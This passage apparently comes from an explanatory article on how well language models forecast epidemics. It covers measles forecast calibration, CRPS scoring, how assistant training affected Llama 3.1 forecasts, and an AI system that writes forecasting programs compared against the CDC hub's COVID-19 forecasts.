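Whether the more capable models forecast worse therefore depends on the score. On average, only 21% of measles outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the forecasts' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. Most upper percentiles were too low, but the more capable models came closer to the right coverage. They had poor CRPS because in some cases they overshot by a wide margin. The study averaged unscaled scores, so a few very large errors could determine a model's rank, and a log-scale CRPS might give a weaker correlation.

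A separate experiment suggests the errors weren't always rare. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. At 210 days, this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The newest model in the main comparison was Claude Opus 4.6, so later models may behave differently.

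A language model can also write forecasting programs instead of estimating percentiles itself. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs, test them on past data and revise them repeatedly. For US COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, the programs' forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC hub's combined forecast. The test was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, so the programs may have had corrected counts that the hub's teams lacked at the time. Many of the most successful programs also combined recent trends with averages from earlier years, which don't exist for a new disease.
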